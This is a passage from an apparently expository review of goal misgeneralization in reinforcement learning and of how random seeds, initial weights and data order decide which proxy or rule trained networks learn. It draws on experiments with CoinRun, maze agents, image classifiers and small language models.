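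Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may use simpler features, or features that the network is biased towards learning. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can go right without recognizing a coin. A proxy may also give more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

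These advantages come from the training set-up, so every seed shares them. They can explain why most seeds learn the same goal, but not why a minority learn a different one. They are also hard to use for prediction, because it's often unclear which of two goals is simpler until someone has trained an agent.

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a geometric argument for why networks tend to learn simple goals. A goal that takes fewer weights to specify leaves the other weights free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. In a network with three weights, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the plane. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much room each solution takes up. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly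 outside reinforcement learning.

### Does the recipe fix the odds?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether room alone predicts what a network learns. Imagine drawing random weights for a network over and over, and keeping only the networks that happen to classify every training example correctly. Among those, the share that compute a particular function *f* is

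$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce *f*, and *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit the training set *S*. The formula does not depend on the order in which a network learns. If ordinary training produces each function with about the probability the formula gives, the path training takes hardly matters.

Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates a very wide random network, because drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would be infeasible. They also trained up to a million real networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and identified each network by its answers on 100 further images. About 10³⁰ sets of answers were possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks. These were the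 same sets that were likely under the Gaussian process. A set's probability under training and its probability under the Gaussian process typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

This is good evidence that the recipe fixes the odds for small classifiers, though different seeds can still give different results. If two functions took up equal room, the formula would give them equal probability, and about as many seeds would learn one as the other. An even split between goals is therefore compatible with this view of training. On this view, someone could in principle calculate the proxy fraction before training any agents.

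Classifying digits is very different from learning a goal, though. The networks got about 98 of the 100 test images right, so the common functions differed on only a few images. A coin-seeker and an agent that goes right, by contrast, behave differently in most distinguishing levels. The classifiers also learned from a fixed set of examples, unlike a reinforcement learning agent.

### Do early accidents send runs to different solutions?

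Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. At one extreme, what a network learns early varies from run to run and is permanent. At the other, all runs end up with much the same solution, and late learning often replaces early learning. They are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. One experiment they would like to see would take an agent that learns the wrong proxy half the time and test whether a researcher could pause training early and predict which version will result.

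They also distinguish how well the middle of a run predicts its end from how well one run predicts another, since the two can differ. A proxy fraction near 100% shows that ordinary random variation rarely changes the goal, but a small deliberate change, such as penalizing large weights for the first hundred steps, might still change it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, provide some of the best evidence that changing the seed can change a model's behaviour without changing its ordinary test scores. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They contrast this with a structural failure, where the training data favours a shortcut. Models that differ only in their seed should share a structural failure,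 but they may fail in different ways if the pipeline is underspecified.

In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, then tested them on ordinary photographs, on altered copies, and on photographs of objects in varied settings:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
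| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The seed mattered more than 20 times as much for pixelated images as for ordinary ones, but very little for images with altered brightness. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to accuracy on the altered ones. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the same agents behaved alike with a blue line but differed from one another with a green one.

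The classifiers' scores on pixelated images, however, had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, so most fell between 15% and 25% rather than into two separate groups. CoinRun with the coin always at the end is also underspecified by this definition, yet different seeds seem to give similar results. Underspecification makes a split between seeds possible but doesn't determine its size.

Differences between seeds are much clearer in small language models that learn to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a model should move "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Many training sentences fit both rules. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) found that one type of network's accuracy on the first word of the question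 ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results for 80 seeds on the same task, using test sentences where the grammatical rule scores 100% and the word-order rule scores 0%. For several mixes of training sentences, the seeds formed two clusters, one near each extreme. Whether they split also depended on the network's depth. With one mix, models with three layers formed a single cluster around 70%, following neither rule consistently, while most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%.

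*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) measured accuracy on test sentences of this kind every 2,000 steps. Some seeds kept switching between the rules while others stuck to one, although all had similar, stable accuracy on ordinary sentences. As with the tree-chopping agents, the number of seeds counted as learning a given rule would depend on when researchers tested them.

Other aspects of training vary much less between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 language model training runs, ten at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. Models can train in similar ways and still differ in behavior that their training data doesn't determine.

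### Which features lead in a maze?

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence on how the training recipe affects the goals that reinforcement learning agents learn. They trained agents to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They first trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that, in some training stages, also contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. In total, they trained 298 agents.

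They tested every agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. To see whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The scores, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Each agent therefore had something close to a ranking of objects, although training never rewarded it for having one.

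Shape usually affected these rankings more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

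The researchers produced this path dependence on purpose. The same final task led to different preferences because the networks had learned different things beforehand. Chance events early in a single run might have a similar but smaller effect, but these experiments don't test that.

### A model of salience

Brown and Young explain the preferences with a small model. They describe an object by a vector φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. An agent's value for the object is φ · *Sw*, where *w* is a list of ten numbers that change during training and *S* is a fixed matrix shared by all the agents. Simulated training raises the value of the goal object towards a fixed level, 1/τ. If *w* starts at zero and training reaches that level, the value of another object φ′ is

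$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\phi \cdot SS^{T}\phi}$$

The diagonal entries of *SS*ᵀ measure salience, which is how strongly the network learns from each feature. The other entries measure how much training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another.

Take an agent trained on a yellow line, and let yellow have salience *c* and the line shape salience *s*, with no effect of one on the other. A yellow gem shares only the colour and a red line shares only the shape, so if red and the gem shape add nothing of their own, the values are

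$$v(\text{yellow gem}) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{c}{c+s}, \qquad v(\text{red line}) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{s}{c+s}$$

For example, if 1/τ = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 3, the gem is worth 1 and the line is worth 3, so an agent that reaches one of them chooses the line with probability σ(2), or 88%. With the same τ, if *c* = *s*, both are worth 2 and the probability is 50%.

Brown and Young's fitted matrix reproduces the difference between crosses and diamonds. In it, shape contributes about 67% of the value of a red cross but only 44% for a red diamond.

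The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, on a scale where zero is perfect and guessing all outcomes equally often scores 0.368. A version that ignored the first stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that included both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. On average, the order of training mattered much less than what the agent had trained on.

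These results don't measure how much seeds vary, because each pipeline was run with only one seed. Fitting feature values separately to each agent's choices reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.125. Differences between seeds could account for some of that reduction, but so could any effect of the recipe that the model leaves out. The two-stage agents also aren't independent samples, because they started as copies of first-stage agents and would inherit any accident in the original runs.

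The model also gives every run of a recipe the same preferences. When two features are equally salient, it predicts that every agent will be indifferent between them, not that half the agents will follow each one. To explain a split, the model would need some variation between seeds.

### A lead and some noise

One simple way to add that variation is to suppose that two cues compete during training. Averaged over seeds, one cue leads by an amount Δ. Each seed adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ (a number here, unlike the function σ above), and each agent ends up following whichever cue is ahead. The leading cue then wins in a fraction

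$$P(\Delta + \sigma z > 0) = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$$

of runs, where *z* is a standard normal random number and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is an illustration, not a model fitted to any of the experiments.

| Average lead | Share of seeds that follow the leading cue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 69% |
| 1σ | 84% |
| 2σ | 98% |
| 3σ | 99.9% |

The noise is equally large in every row, so results can be lopsided even when runs aren't nearly identical, as long as the differences between runs are small compared with the leading cue's advantage. If the proxy is the leading cue, the share of runs that learn it is the proxy fraction.

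The illustration also implies that small changes to a recipe matter most when the split is close to even. Raising the lead from 0 to 0.5σ moves the share from 50% to 69%, but raising it from 2σ to 2.5σ moves the share only from 97.7% to 99.4%. That would fit the maze experiments, where plain backgrounds changed the balance between agents that followed red and green lines. It also suggests that a recipe under which nearly every seed learns the proxy could pass through a range of split results as designers add levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

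A single proxy fraction can't test this, because any fraction matches some value of Δ/σ. Researchers would need to change the strength of one cue in steps and train perhaps 100 seeds at each step. If one step raised the fraction from 50% to 84%, another step of the same size should raise it to about 98%. If the fraction stayed at 84%, the illustration would be wrong. Researchers would also need to measure the lead separately to make sure the steps were equal, for example by training agents on each cue alone and comparing how fast they learn.

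Another test is whether individual agents prefer one cue when the two are equally strong. If most don't, then agents aren't committing to whichever cue is ahead. There is already some evidence of this. The three-layer language models that clustered around 70% followed neither rule consistently, and many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had no strong preference between red and green lines. The illustration can apply only to recipes whose agents usually commit to one goal.

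### Initial weights or the order of experience?

The noise could come from the initial weights, from what the network learns from first, or from both. In reinforcement learning, experiments that separate these sources have measured scores instead of goals. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned the Atari game Breakout with every source of randomness under control, so that five runs gave identical results. The researchers then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each:

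| What varied | Standard deviation of final scores, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 44% |
| Exploratory moves | 17% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 12% |
| Choice of past experiences for each update | 7% |

Five runs are too few to rank these sources reliably, but the rounding result shows how easily runs diverge. Those agents began with the same weights and random choices, and they made the same moves for tens of thousands of steps before tiny numerical differences grew large enough to change a move.

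The amount of variation also depends on the training method. Bjorck and colleagues traced many failed runs in their simulated walking task to overly large signals inside the network, which left it almost unable to learn. Normalizing those signals and making a few other changes cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. A designer may therefore be able to change σ in the illustration as well as Δ.

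The effects of initial weights and data order are easier to separate in supervised learning, because the researcher chooses the order of the data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 2,100 training runs that used separate seeds for the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The two contributed comparable amounts of variation in performance. Some initial weights also did well on several different tasks.

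*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives similar results for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had independent effects that added up, varying both should have given about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with five models in each group, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation. If so, there may be no meaningful answer to what percentage of a split comes from the initial weights.

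A third language model experiment, in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), looked at which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training. This seemed to depend somewhat more on data order than on initial weights.

Data order can also change how a model generalizes. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects were the same. All runs of a given model began with identical weights, so only the order and grouping of the training images varied. For one of the two best models, two of the five seeds did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images. For the other, one of the five did. This is closer to a split in goals than a difference in loss is, but the weaker runs may have learned a poor version of the right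 rule rather than a different rule.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a set-up that avoids this ambiguity. Small models learn to classify strings of parentheses, and the training data fits two rules. One requires the parentheses to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. On test strings that separate the rules, a model scores 100% if it follows the nesting rule and 0% if it follows the counting rule. A separate "shuffle seed" fixes the order of all 1 million training examples, so models with different initial weights can train on the same examples in the same order.

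Reinforcement learning experiments can't fully reproduce this design, because agents with different initial weights will soon gather different data, even if they train on the same levels in the same order.

A researcher could avoid the problem by saving an agent at several points in training, starting perhaps 20 new runs from each saved copy with fresh randomness, and recording which goal each run learns. If runs that branch off after 100,000 steps still split between the goals, but those that branch off after a million steps all learn the same one, then the goal became fixed between those two points. This would also answer Hebbar and Hubinger's question about how early a researcher can predict which proxy an agent will learn.
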